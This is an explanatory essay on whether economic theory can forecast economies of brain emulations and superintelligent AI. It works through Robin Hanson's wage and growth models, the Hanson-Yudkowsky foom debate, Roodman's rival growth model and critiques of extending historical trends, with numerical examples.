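# Can economics predict how superintelligent and emulated minds would behave?

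## What is being forecast, and what economic theories are built from

Economics is the study of how people produce goods, trade them and divide the proceeds. Almost all of its evidence comes from economies in which humans did the work and made the decisions. Since the 1990s, a few economists have applied its theories to economies that do not exist yet, in which software does most of the work. The best known, Robin Hanson of George Mason University, has made forecasts about both computer copies of human brains and machine intelligence in general. His critics doubt that theories built on human economies can support such forecasts.

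In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) supposes that a computer runs a working copy of a contract lawyer's brain and that somebody offers to pay for a second copy. She might agree if the second copy's wages would cover its hardware and leave it a life worth living. A lender could put up the money, because the copy can start work at once and repay the loan. She and any other lawyer who reasons like her therefore keep making copies. Each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers, and the wage drops until it nears the lowest that any one of them will accept. This would happen even if most copied lawyers refused to make more copies, as long as the willing ones were too numerous to conspire to keep wages up. Hanson adds that copying would favour minds content with little, which pushes pay towards the subsistence wage, the amount that only just covers the cost of keeping a human or copied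 worker running.

Hanson begins the essay by conceding that most attempts to look far ahead end in "a fog of possibilities". He makes an exception for this scenario because he thinks cheap copying would have sharp consequences whatever else had changed by then. His reasoning is ordinary economics. If the supply of some kind of worker can expand without limit at a given cost, competition drives pay down to that cost. Economists have plenty of evidence about competition among workers, but all of it concerns workers who take some twenty years to raise and train.

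### The minds in question

An emulation, or em, is a working copy of a particular human brain run on a computer, which someone can copy, speed up, pause or delete. Hanson called it an "upload" in 1994. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview with Horgan on Scientific American's blog network, he compared making one to moving old software to a new machine. An engineer can make the new computer behave like the old one and then run the old program without understanding it. Doing this for a brain would take cheap computers, scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and models of how each type of brain cell processes signals. Hanson expected all of these within roughly a century.

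At the end of 2026 nobody has emulated a human brain or come near it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, at about one cubic millimetre. Researchers had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Mapping is much further along in small animals, with complete wiring diagrams for a roundworm and the fruit fly. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the diagram of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. But a modeller cannot work out from wiring alone how the cells behave, and no method can yet record more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once while distinguishing each cell.

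The closest thing to a working emulation is a model of a fly, and neuroscientists dispute it. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a model of about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections that controls a simulated body as it moves towards food, grooms itself and feeds. The company says the model largely lacks learning, hormonal change and internal states such as hunger, among other things. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports a control experiment that Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington posted two weeks after Eon's announcement. The group connected a simulated worm's nervous system to a fly's body and trained the combination to walk. If a worm's nervous system can make a fly's body walk, then walking is weak evidence that anyone has copied a fly's brain.

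Estimates of the time needed to emulate a human brain run to decades. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, someone who worked on the 2025 report thinks it likely within "the next few decades" and rules out the next few years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives the same range, but an Allen Institute scientist also worked on that report, so the two estimates are hardly independent. In the University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain*, researchers consider a full synaptic map of 86 billion neurons far beyond present technical and economic means.

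The other kind of mind being forecast is one that engineers build without copying anyone's brain. A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves the abilities it uses to improve itself. Foom is a very fast, local jump in ability through that process, where "local" means that a single system or project pulls away from the rest of the world. Hanson debated the likelihood of foom with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who took the prospect far more seriously than Hanson did.

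Here the technology has moved much faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents, working alone, succeed at 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The rate is 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves finished models to users. That is a large share of a research job but well short of superintelligence. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports the company's caveat that some of the rise since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over.

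OpenAI defines recursive self-improvement loosely, as AI accelerating the development of later AI, and in that sense it has begun. The stricter process, in which a system drives its own improvement, has not visibly started. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore et al., 2026) notes that AI writes most new code at several leading laboratories, but it found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its successors. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a Princeton-led team gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to work on the questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors rejected both results. But the boundary between the two kinds of self-improvement is shifting. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea in GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Infobae reports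 that, for its November successor, some of them described ideas worked out in conversation with the company's coding assistant.

Hanson's forecast depends on the order in which these technologies arrive. His 1994 essay supposes that emulations come before human-level AI, and he warned that many of its conclusions may no longer hold once AI becomes cheap enough to compete. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) asked 67 experts which kind of conscious computer system would appear first, and they thought machine-learning systems more likely than brain simulations. The survey asked about consciousness rather than usefulness at work, but the answer fits the state of the two technologies. Emulations are still a good test of economic theory. An em would have a human mind in different circumstances, so an economist who cannot forecast how ems would behave has little hope of forecasting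 minds that differ from ours in every respect.

### The parts of a theory

An economic theory begins with assumptions about agents (what they want and how they choose), the constraints they face, and institutions, such as who may own what and which debts a court will enforce. To get numbers from the theory, economists add parameters and estimate them from data. A model is an abstraction, which means it deliberately keeps some features of a thing and omits the rest so that different things can be compared.

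The growth model in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* is small enough to take apart. Its core is a standard equation for output:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Y is output, A the general level of technology, L labour, M ordinary computers and K all other capital. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. If α is 0.25, one percent more labour yields about 0.25 percent more output. Hanson then adds L = H + U, where H is human labour and U the labour of machines intelligent enough to replace it. The agents are investors who move money to wherever it earns most. The main constraints are that doubling every input yields less than double the output, and that computers cost money, though their price falls each year. As for institutions, wages are competitive, and whoever finances a machine worker can collect from what it earns.

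From these assumptions Hanson derives the rate of steady growth. While machines are too expensive to replace people, it is

(growth of A + α × growth of H + γ × rate of fall in computer prices) ÷ (1 − β − γ)

He chose parameter values that he considered conservative: 0.25 for α, 0.5 for β and 0.02 for γ. He assumed that technology grows at 1 percent a year and population at 1.5 percent, and that computer prices halve every two years, a continuous decline of about 34.7 percent a year. The numerator is then 2.07 percent and the denominator 0.48, which gives growth of 4.3 percent a year, close to what had been normal for the world economy. Once machines can do all the work of people, labour's 0.25 is added to the computer share. The numerator becomes 10.4 percent and the denominator 0.23, so growth jumps to 45 percent a year. Wages fall as fast as computer prices, because investors keep adding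 machine workers until a worker earns no more than a computer must earn to cover its cost.

The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that L = H + U is weak. It treats a machine worker as a perfect replacement for a human one. When Hanson wrote the paper in 1998, U had been zero in every year of recorded history. The ordinary growth figures describe the economy people knew, but no observations supported the step from 4.3 percent to 45 percent.

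### Compression and the edge of the data

A theory compresses data when it reproduces many observations from a shorter rule. Compression is much of what scientists mean by explanation, but a rule that does well in sample (on the cases used to build it) may fail out of sample (on other cases).

An invented café has tried five prices for a cup of coffee, and two rules each summarise its sales. The first is a straight line, 100 minus ten times the price. The second is a curve, 107 divided by price^0.415.

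| Price | Cups sold | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 81 | 80 | 80 |
| $2.50 | 73 | 75 | 73 |
| $3.00 | 69 | 70 | 68 |
| $3.50 | 65 | 65 | 64 |
| $4.00 | 59 | 60 | 60 |
| $400 | never tried | −3,900 | 9 |

Each rule summarises five observations with two numbers and is off by at most two cups. The café's records give no reason to prefer either rule. At a price of $400, the line predicts sales of minus 3,900 cups and the curve predicts nine, while the true figure is presumably zero.

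An economist would have expected the fitted curve to fail, because nobody can buy a negative amount, buyers have budgets, and there is another café down the road. Reasons like these let a theory apply further beyond the data than a fitted curve can, which is why economists do not regard their forecasts as mere extrapolation. But the reasons must also hold in the new setting, where there may not be another café.

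Brain researchers face the same difficulty. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it only matches a system's outputs, and an emulation if it matches them by reproducing their internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation. It could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if it were asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up.

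Theories can also fail against existing data, which is more useful because the failure shows up early. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* discusses a model of automation by the economist Joseph Zeira in which long-run growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by one minus capital's share of income. Automation raises that share. If it rose from a third to a half, technological progress of 1 percent a year would yield growth of 2 percent instead of 1.5. Automation has been under way since the industrial revolution, so under this model growth rates and capital's share should have risen together. But Nicholas Kaldor, in his classic 1961 summary of the evidence, described both as roughly stable. We have no data for a similar test of theories about an economy of emulated minds, such as copied lawyers.

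### Growth, wages and conduct

An economist may forecast how fast an economy will grow, what prices and wages will be, or how the agents in it will behave. These forecasts depend on different assumptions, so a reader can reasonably trust one more than another.

Growth forecasts require the least knowledge of minds. Hanson's forecast of 45 percent growth depends on shares of output, a price trend and how easily machines replace people, but not on how the machines feel. The direction of change deserves more confidence than the exact figure, which is sensitive to the inputs. Hanson reports that raising the output shares by a fifth, while keeping growth before the transition about the same, cuts the economy's doubling time from 18 months to under six.

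The wage forecast depends more on tastes and law than the growth forecast does. Suppose customers still want some services from humans, enough to keep human labour's exponent at 0.05 instead of zero. In Hanson's model, the economy then doubles every 27 months, which is slower than before but still very fast, and human wages rise with output instead of collapsing. A law against copying would also change the outcome in the lawyer example, a possibility Hanson discussed in 1994. Falling wages need not mean falling income, because people who own a steady share of the capital could grow richer while their wages fell towards zero.

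Conduct is the hardest of the three to forecast because it depends on what the agents want. Ems would inherit human desires, as Hanson told Horgan, whereas the desires of a designed system depend on its designers. Even for ems, Hanson found it hard to predict whether they would value having copies more or less than people value having children. He avoids this problem by arguing that, whatever the typical em wants, selection will lead those that copy themselves profitably to outnumber the others. Forecasting which minds survive requires far less psychology than forecasting what any given mind will do.

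### How the argument developed

For a long time few economists took part. In *The Economics of Science Fiction*, Hanson complained that science-fiction writers combined careful physics with laughable economics, while professional economists looking more than a few years ahead ignored particular technologies and assumed that the economy would go on working much as it does today. The main dates are these:

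- **March 1994:** Hanson's essay on uploads, with its argument about copying and wages.
- **October 1998:** Hanson's growth model of machine intelligence.
- **Late 2008:** Hanson and Yudkowsky debate foom on the blog Overcoming Bias.
- **2016:** Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. A *Book Review* (2016) on the blog Slate Star Codex quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, whose usual response to Hanson's research is "No way! Impossible!", followed by years of thinking about it.
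- **September 2025:** Economists gather at Stanford for NBER's *Economics of Transformative AI Workshop, Fall 2025* (2025), a meeting of the National Bureau of Economic Research, the main American network of academic economists.
- **2025:** Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025), in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, set out nine "grand challenges", growth and the distribution of income among them.
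- **2026:** Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, publish a survey of economists, AI specialists, skilled forecasters and the public.

The 69 economists and the other experts in that survey disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon such AI would arrive. Better forecasts of the technology would therefore not resolve most of their disagreement.

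Four positions have formed on this question. Hanson holds that concepts economists have tested across many human societies will also apply to new kinds of mind. Yudkowsky and those who agree with him reply that we can learn little from human economies about minds that can redesign themselves. A third group accepts the economics but thinks the textbook categories are misleading, since a program that can be bought like a machine and work like an employee doesn't fit neatly into "capital" or "labour". Growth economists mostly make conditional claims. They use models to work out what would have to be true for growth to explode, such as how easily machines would have to replace people in the last few tasks.

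## The case for trusting tested economic concepts

Hanson argued for using economic concepts in blog posts from late 2008, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky had complained that people forecast AI by surface analogy, picking a past event that looks similar and expecting the same again. In "Abstraction, Not Analogy", Hanson replied that every comparison relies on some abstraction, and that it is good if the features it keeps are the ones that matter for the purpose.

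He gave the example of a hammer, whose features are deep or superficial only relative to a purpose. Someone who wants to know how hard it hits needs to know its length, the mass of its head and how much energy goes into recoil. Someone packing a toolbox needs to know its volume and mass, and someone decorating a wall needs to know its texture and colours. The decorator may therefore see the hammer as similar to a mask, but that similarity is useless for packing a toolbox.

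A forecaster of economic growth can treat machine minds in the same way. Hanson described Yudkowsky's scenario in terms familiar to growth economists, as a largely self-contained system whose capacity depends mainly on its knowledge, and which suddenly grows faster because knowledge feeds back into growth more strongly than before. The arrivals of farming and industry also fit that description, though farms and computers have little else in common. Hanson added that thousands of researchers had spent decades testing the concepts of growth economics on systems of this kind. He calls such concepts vetted abstractions, meaning that many people have tested them against data and against rival concepts.

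The economic concept of labour shows how that testing can help. Simple models use a single quantity of labour, which combines the number of workers, their hours, their training and how fast they think. Hanson pointed out that a model which includes only the speed of thought implicitly holds the others constant. Using the existing concept avoids this mistake, which a forecaster starting from scratch could easily make.

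The argument's weak point is its choice of categories. Yudkowsky objected that putting farming and self-improving AI in the same category already assumes most of the conclusion. Hanson replied that he took these categories from economics, a field with a long record, and did not invent them for the debate.

### Testing nearby

Two weeks later, in "Test Near, Apply Far", Hanson explained why the record matters. Companies often asked him whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could forecast the distant future. He said they could, but advised anyone with doubts to test the markets on questions that would resolve soon and that other methods were also forecasting. Similarly, he argued that if a theorist explains the great voids in the universe by a new kind of matter, we should want to find or make some of that matter nearby before believing the explanation.

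New concepts are easy to invent. Suppose only five in every hundred are good. Researchers with plenty of data will soon discard most of the other ninety-five, but without data all hundred survive, and a forecaster who picks one at random has a one-in-twenty chance of picking a good one. Hanson concluded that people who want to understand something distant should rely on concepts that have worked in familiar cases.

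Starting with familiar concepts is good advice, but they may not be enough. A concept may pass every test in familiar cases because some condition it depends on never varied in them. Yudkowsky asked which concepts, tested before humans existed, would have let anyone foresee human intelligence. Hanson conceded that some imaginable observers would not have had enough evidence to do a decent job of it.

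Hanson asks that a forecaster's confidence reflect how well a concept has been vetted and how close the new application is to the cases on which people vetted it. He is not proposing a ban on untested ideas, and he sees no sharp line in either respect. For instance, the claim that extra workers push down wages has a long record. Copied lawyers are some distance from the cases in that record, and designed minds with unfamiliar desires are further away.

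In a later post, *Vet Abstractions*, Hanson says his main criticism of discussions of AI risk is that they neglect to vet their abstractions. He thinks educated people trust abstractions too much because they gain status by mastering them and very little by noticing when they fail. He says new graduates overestimate how productive their schooling will make them at work, and that they improve over the next few years mostly by learning details. He suggests checking an abstraction by trying it on examples, by looking for patterns in the examples and seeing whether it fits them, or by comparing its results with those of a related abstraction that applies to the same cases. But he admits that there is no general method.

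One reader replied that learned and respected people ran medicine before the twentieth century and got most of it wrong. A profession can use an idea for a long time without testing it properly, as a recent example from economics suggests. Economists usually assume that productivity grows exponentially, by a fixed percentage each year. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) compares this with a model in which productivity grows by a fixed amount each year. If it starts at 100 and gains 2 a year, growth is 2 percent at first but only 1 percent by the time the level reaches 200. The fixed-amount model did better across countries and periods, even when the researchers initially gave it low odds. If this result is right, thousands of economists had been using the wrong curve for productivity, one of their most basic quantities.

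### Competition

In Wright's *Robin Hanson on Distant Futures and Aliens*, a podcast interview, Hanson calls competition one of the most robust things we can use to predict strange worlds. Organisms competed for billions of years before any could form an expectation about a rival, so competition requires very little of the minds involved. Hanson does not think everything economists know about people will carry over to other minds.

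He then adds concepts that apply only to more capable agents. An agent that senses, remembers and chooses can be described as a kind of computer. Decision theory (the study of how to choose under uncertainty) becomes useful if the agent has goals and is uncertain about the world, and game theory becomes useful if it can also anticipate what others will do. Agents who see that they could all do better together have a use for language, law and organisations. Each step adds an assumption about the agents, which gives a forecaster some idea of what must stay true for each concept to apply.

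He was much more doubtful about generalising from how human groups behave. He told Wright that the range of possible minds is enormous and that close study of the differences among human groups is not a reliable guide to it. He also said that the industrial revolution would have been hard to anticipate a thousand years ago, which should make forecasters cautious.

Competition is a sound starting point, but it predicts little unless we also know what the competitors are competing for and whether any of them can shut the others out. Hanson expects competition to stay strong but acknowledges that it could become limited. In his lawyer example, wages fall only if the competitors cannot collude.

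### History as a sequence of growth modes

Hanson's most ambitious use of growth economics is in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). He asks whether a short series of growth modes can describe the last two million years of the world economy. A growth mode is a long period in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady rate.

He began with estimates of world output by the economic historian Brad De Long. Nobody kept accounts for most of that time, but consumption per head was roughly constant, so De Long could infer output from population. Hanson replaced the oldest population figures with newer ones, which gave him 54 data points. He then fitted three exponential curves and joined each to the next with a standard formula from economics:

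combined output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the output of the old mode, y is that of the new one, and a measures how easily one replaces the other. The change is sudden when a is high and slow when a is near zero. The best-fitting value of a was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming. A sudden change makes sense there because the two ways of life competed for land and labour. The change to industry was slower, with a best fit of 0.094. Better farming released workers for factories and factories improved farming, so the two grew together for a long time.

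The version of May 2000 gives these doubling times. The last column follows from them.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 times |

The average error was 1.7 percent. Hanson then assumed that any further speed-up would resemble one of the last three. Dividing 6.3 years by each ratio gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the economy. In his example, a new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, and within six years the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

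The paper also considers why faster growth did not begin earlier. A new mode of growth may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. It may then exist for a while as a small, fast-growing sector inside a slow economy. Scientific journals may be one such sector. Their number has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when the world economy still took about a century to double. The economy later reached a similar pace.

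Suppose an economist living before the industrial revolution had known the doubling times for brains, hunting and farming. Dividing farming's 909 years by each of the two earlier speed-ups would have produced a forecast of an economy that doubles every four to six years. The modern economy has taken 15 to 20 years to double, so the forecast would have been too fast by a factor of about two to five. A forecast that farming's pace would continue would have been wrong by a factor of about fifty. This comparison is the best evidence for Hanson's inference, though it is only one success and relies on figures that nobody had at the time.

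Hanson also refitted his models to the data up to 1900 and checked them against the following century, when world output rose 37-fold by his figures. A simpler model, a sum of four exponential curves, predicted a 35-fold increase, and his preferred three-mode model predicted 22-fold. But industry was well under way by 1900, so the test shows that such a model can follow a growth mode that has already begun, which is much easier than predicting a new one.

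### How much three speed-ups can support

By the standard of "Test Near, Apply Far", this forecast is less well supported than the economics it borrows from. Economists have used exponential growth and Hanson's joining formula in many settings, but nobody had tested the claim that each mode outpaces the last by a similar factor. Hanson wrote that, as far as he knew, no one had formally modelled history in this way before. He found a new pattern in a handful of cases and applied it to something very distant. He was suitably cautious in the final version, Hanson (2000), which says that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

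The suggestion is weakly supported. If we treat the logarithms of the three speed-ups as random draws from one bell curve, the usual 95 percent range for a fourth runs from a doubling time of three or four days to one of seven or eight weeks. Even that range would be remarkable to know. But one of the three speed-ups starts from the size of animal brains, which Hanson acknowledges is not obviously comparable with economic output. Without it, the same calculation gives a range from slower growth than industry's to a doubling about every hour.

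The pattern also depends on which model one fits. Hanson's sum of four exponentials has as many adjustable numbers as his three-mode model and almost the same average error, 1.8 percent. It splits the industrial revolution in two, with output doubling every 58 years from about 1730 and every 15 years from about 1903. The last two speed-ups are then roughly fifteenfold and fourfold, far below a hundredfold. Depending on which past speed-up repeats, the next doubling time could be about three weeks, five weeks, one year or four years. The data give little basis for choosing between the two models, yet one implies that output would double in weeks, while the other allows growth not far above that of a fast-growing country.

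The dates are less certain still. If the industrial era lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next transition in the three-mode model would have come in 1976 or 1996, before Hanson published the figures. Another way of counting doublings gave 2067 or 2075. He concluded from his 1900 test that the model estimated timing less reliably than growth rates.

A more basic problem is that the oldest data may be wrong. Only two of Hanson's population figures are from before 10,000 BC, and they largely determine his estimate of how fast the hunting economy grew. Roodman (2020) questioned both in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. One comes from genetic evidence about the ancestors of living people, who may not have been everyone alive at the time. The other, half a million people, appears to be an error, because the density and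 area in the original paper multiply to 9.65 million. When Roodman wrote to Kenneth Weiss, who wrote that paper, Weiss readily assumed he had made a mistake.

Hanson's statements of the forecast have varied too. His summary of the 1998 version gives a doubling time between one month and four years, while the final version gives one of days. The blog post *Testing My Growth Model* gives a month or less, and *AI Risk Again* (2023) gives every few months or faster, at some point in the next few centuries. All of these would transform the world, but the differences still matter because a business that doubles every four years would need quite different plans from one that doubles every four days.

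### A rival reading of the same history

Roodman, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, fitted a model without separate modes. In his model growth speeds up continuously as the economy gets larger. Leaving out random shocks and a small term for depreciation, it is

growth rate = s × Y^B

where Y is world output and s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, a larger economy grows faster, perhaps because more people have more ideas and everyone can use them. Using data from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman estimated B at 0.55.

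With that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent, so the next doubling takes about a third less time. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next three take about 14, 9 and 6 years. The intervals shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into about 63 years. The model therefore predicts infinite output on a definite date, which Roodman's median estimate puts at 2047. Other choices of data moved the estimate by a decade or so.

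Roodman takes the infinite output in his model as a sign that the model omits something that will eventually matter, such as natural resources. When he let economic activity deplete resources in a related model, output shot up and then collapsed to zero. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. In Hanson's scenario, by contrast, the economy moves to a new steady growth rate and may stay there for many doublings.

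In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population and found that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Hanson writes that such results soon became infamous as warnings against taking a model too literally. He had tried a simple accelerating curve himself, but preferred his modes because the curve's average error was 10 percent and it reached infinity in 2004. Roodman's version is harder to dismiss because it allows for random shocks, such as an epidemic that delays an invention by centuries, and so doesn't assume that history had to follow a single path. It also needs only four adjustable numbers, half as many as Hanson's model.

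Output grew much faster in 1820, 1870 and 1913 than Roodman's model predicts, and since 1960 growth has fallen further and further below its predictions. Hanson's account better fits an abrupt industrial revolution followed by steady growth, because it includes a separate mode for industry.

But growth in recent decades has also been too slow for Hanson's preferred model. Under its formula, growth in 2020 should have been midway between the rates of farming and industry, or about 5.5 percent a year, which would double output in 12 to 13 years. Roodman reports that world output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. This comparison slightly understates recent growth, because De Long's figures include an allowance of about 0.7 percent a year for better and more varied goods, and the recent figures don't. Adding it still leaves growth below Hanson's curve.

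Archaeology has not settled the choice between Hanson and Roodman either. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson argues that the change from foraging to farming should have been about as smooth as the change to industry, with growth picking up gradually from around 100,000 years ago. He cites stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than archaeologists had thought and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with artefacts typical of much later villages. These finds are evidence against a sudden revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago, which his model rules out, but Roodman's continuous acceleration would also produce gradual change.

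*A Note on Historical Economic Growth* leaves open whether growth accelerated continuously or a new mode of growth appeared about 200 years ago. Ben Garfinkel is more sceptical of continuous acceleration in his essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* He found that a model often used to explain the acceleration may no longer predict it if one estimates a key number from more recent data, and he thinks the model probably exaggerates how much innovation drove growth before modern times. He finds it plausible that the industrial revolution was a distinct change of phase, which is closer to Hanson's view, but he sees less reason than others do to expect another growth explosion.

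Hanson and Roodman both find that much faster growth is possible within this century. Because they worked from much the same population estimates, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

### When a trend may be extended

In *AI Risk Again*, Hanson inferred from past transitions that the next would last about a decade, which he thought was plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal faults in AI systems. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, objected more generally in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023) that he could see the trend but no rule that justified extending it.

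Shapira imagines someone asking whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would kill everyone on Earth. The explosion would wreck the economy in minutes, whereas past economic transitions took years or longer, but nobody would treat that difference in speed as evidence about the bomb's effects. We would work out the blast and the economic damage from what we know of their causes. We might then consult economic trends if the answer was a damaged economy that slowly recovers, but if it was extinction, we would say that the trends obviously do not apply. Shapira suspects that the real decision always comes from reasoning about causes, and that we bring in the trend only once we know it agrees.

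He also argues that scientists make progress by finding mechanisms that predict more kinds of observation from fewer bits of information. He rejects the idea that science works by expecting the future to resemble the past, and he gives no weight to similarity between events by itself.

Hanson could answer the bomb example with the hammer example. We choose an abstraction to suit the purpose, and a theory of how knowledge accumulates is no use for predicting a blast. But we must know something about how bombs work to see that the theory doesn't suit this purpose, so Shapira is right that causal reasoning has to come first. He goes too far if he means that trends then have nothing to add. A doctor may know exactly how a drug lowers blood pressure and still need a trial to find out by how much.

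Shapira's test of fewer bits counts more heavily against the growth modes. Although eight numbers reproduce 54 observations spanning two million years, which is impressive compression, the forecast depends on the claim that each mode is a hundred or more times as fast as the last, and that claim compresses only three ratios.

In the comments, Hanson replied that Shapira called his use of historical trends arbitrary but offered no other basis for estimating rates, only an appeal to uncertainty. He added that the feared outcome depends on several other unlikely assumptions, and that showing them to be logically possible is not enough. The answer he received was that possible AI designs include simple ones that can plan extremely well, so there is no clear reason why the path to the first of them should be long. That answer is about which designs can exist and doesn't estimate how quickly anyone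 will build one, so Hanson's complaint about rates stands.

Hanson's estimate is the only one, but it is imprecise. The decade he allows for catching faults in AI is based on the same few transitions as his doubling times, and in *Testing My Growth Model* he had allowed five years for the change.

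## The emulation economy as a worked forecast

Hanson bases his wage forecast on supply and demand, not on the history of growth modes, which economists have tested far less thoroughly. A few simple figures are enough to follow the forecast from start to finish.

### From copying to the subsistence wage

Suppose 100,000 human accountants each earn $80,000 a year. For simplicity, assume employers always spend $8 billion a year on accountants, so halving the wage doubles the number they hire. A company then emulates a good accountant. Running one em at human speed costs $4,000 a year for the computer, energy and cooling.

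At the old wage, anyone who runs an extra copy gains $76,000 a year. More people therefore run copies, and the wage falls as the number of accountants rises.

| Accountants at work | Wage | Yearly gain from one more copy |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $80,000 | $76,000 |
| 200,000 | $40,000 | $36,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| 1,600,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| 2,000,000 | $4,000 | $0 |

Owners stop copying at two million accountants, because the next one would earn less than it costs to run. The elasticity of labour supply measures how much the number of workers responds to pay. It is almost infinite for ems, because owners can add copies within hours if the wage is slightly above $4,000 and stop running them if it is below that. For human accountants it stays low for years at a time, since newcomers have to train.

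Employers' demand then determines how many accountants there are, but not what they earn. If employers doubled their spending to $16 billion, 100,000 human accountants would earn twice as much. In the em economy, employers would spend the same money on four million accountants at $4,000 each. Faster ems don't change the result, as long as an em that thinks ten times as fast costs ten times as much to run.

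Human wages fall with em wages because clients have no reason to pay a person $80,000 for work they can buy for $4,000. A human accountant could retrain, but someone can train a single em for the new job and copy it. People who compete with ems end up earning an em's wage, which may not cover their food.

Hanson's forecast in *The Age of Em* (2016) is slightly less severe. He expects almost all wages to fall to at most about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once companies have scanned roughly a thousand people who compete for jobs. The accountants would then earn up to $16,000. Wages have to exceed the cost of running an em during its working hours, because an em that works twelve hours a day also needs a computer for the other twelve.

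The derivation assumes that several owners compete. If only one brain could do the job, its owner could charge as much as clients would pay, as a software company does. In a conference talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) suggested that this might not last, because somebody may let anyone copy her for any job, as with open-source software. Rivals could then charge extra only for being better. If the freely available accountant costs $4,000 and a rival does 25 percent more work on the same hardware, the rival can charge at most $5,000.

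The step from em wages to human wages is weaker. In the talk Hanson called falling human wages a very robust prediction, which only draconian intervention around the world could stop. But *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* describes economies in which machines can produce everything without people and human wages still rise. This can happen if people and machines remain slightly different, so that each makes the other more productive. One formula with this property is

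output = (√K + √L)²

where K is machines and L is human labour. With one unit of labour and 100 of machines, output is 121 and the wage is 11. With 10,000 units of machines, output is 10,201 and the wage is 101. Labour's share of output has dropped from 9 percent to 1 percent, but the worker earns nine times as much. For human wages to collapse, ems must be close to perfect replacements for people in whatever work people could still do.

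### How wages can rise before they fall

Machines have been replacing workers for two centuries, while wages have risen enormously. Hanson's 1998 model, which produced the jump from 4.3 to 45 percent growth, is also an attempt to reconcile that history with a later collapse in wages.

In the fuller version of his model, Hanson ranks all jobs by how much better people are at them than computers. Computers do the jobs where the human advantage is smallest, and they take over more jobs as they get cheaper. A computer replaces a person within any one job, but computers and people complement each other across jobs because doing one job better makes the others more valuable. For example, an architect is worth more to a client when a computer can check the structure overnight.

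At the boundary, a person and a machine must cost the same for the same amount of work. Otherwise employers would switch. It follows that

human wage = rent of a computer × human advantage in the boundary job

Here is an invented case in which computer prices halve every two years:

| Year | Computer rent per hour | Human advantage at the boundary | Human wage per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.00 | 2 times | $20 |
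| 2 | $5.00 | 5 times | $25 |
| 4 | $2.50 | 12 times | $30 |
| 6 | $1.25 | 16 times | $20 |
| 8 | $0.63 | 16 times | $10 |

For the first four years, people move into jobs where their advantage over computers grows faster than computers get cheaper, so their wages rise. A worker in year four would have good reason to think automation was making her richer. By year six, the boundary between human and computer work has reached the jobs people do best. People have no jobs left to move into where their advantage is greater, so from then on wages halve each time the price of computers does.

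Wages therefore collapse only if the human advantage has a limit. Hanson points out that wages could keep rising if the advantage grew without limit, and quickly enough, from one job to the next. We cannot learn from his model whether the limit exists, because that depends on what the jobs and machines are actually like.

The change could also be quick. In Hanson's example, the human advantage is three times as large three-quarters of the way along the line as it is a quarter of the way along. If computer prices halved every two years and output per person grew by 22 percent a year, machines could go from doing 25 percent of job types to 75 percent in four years. Output per person would more than double in that time, but under the wage equation wages would fall by a quarter, because the human advantage would triple while computer rent fell by three-quarters.

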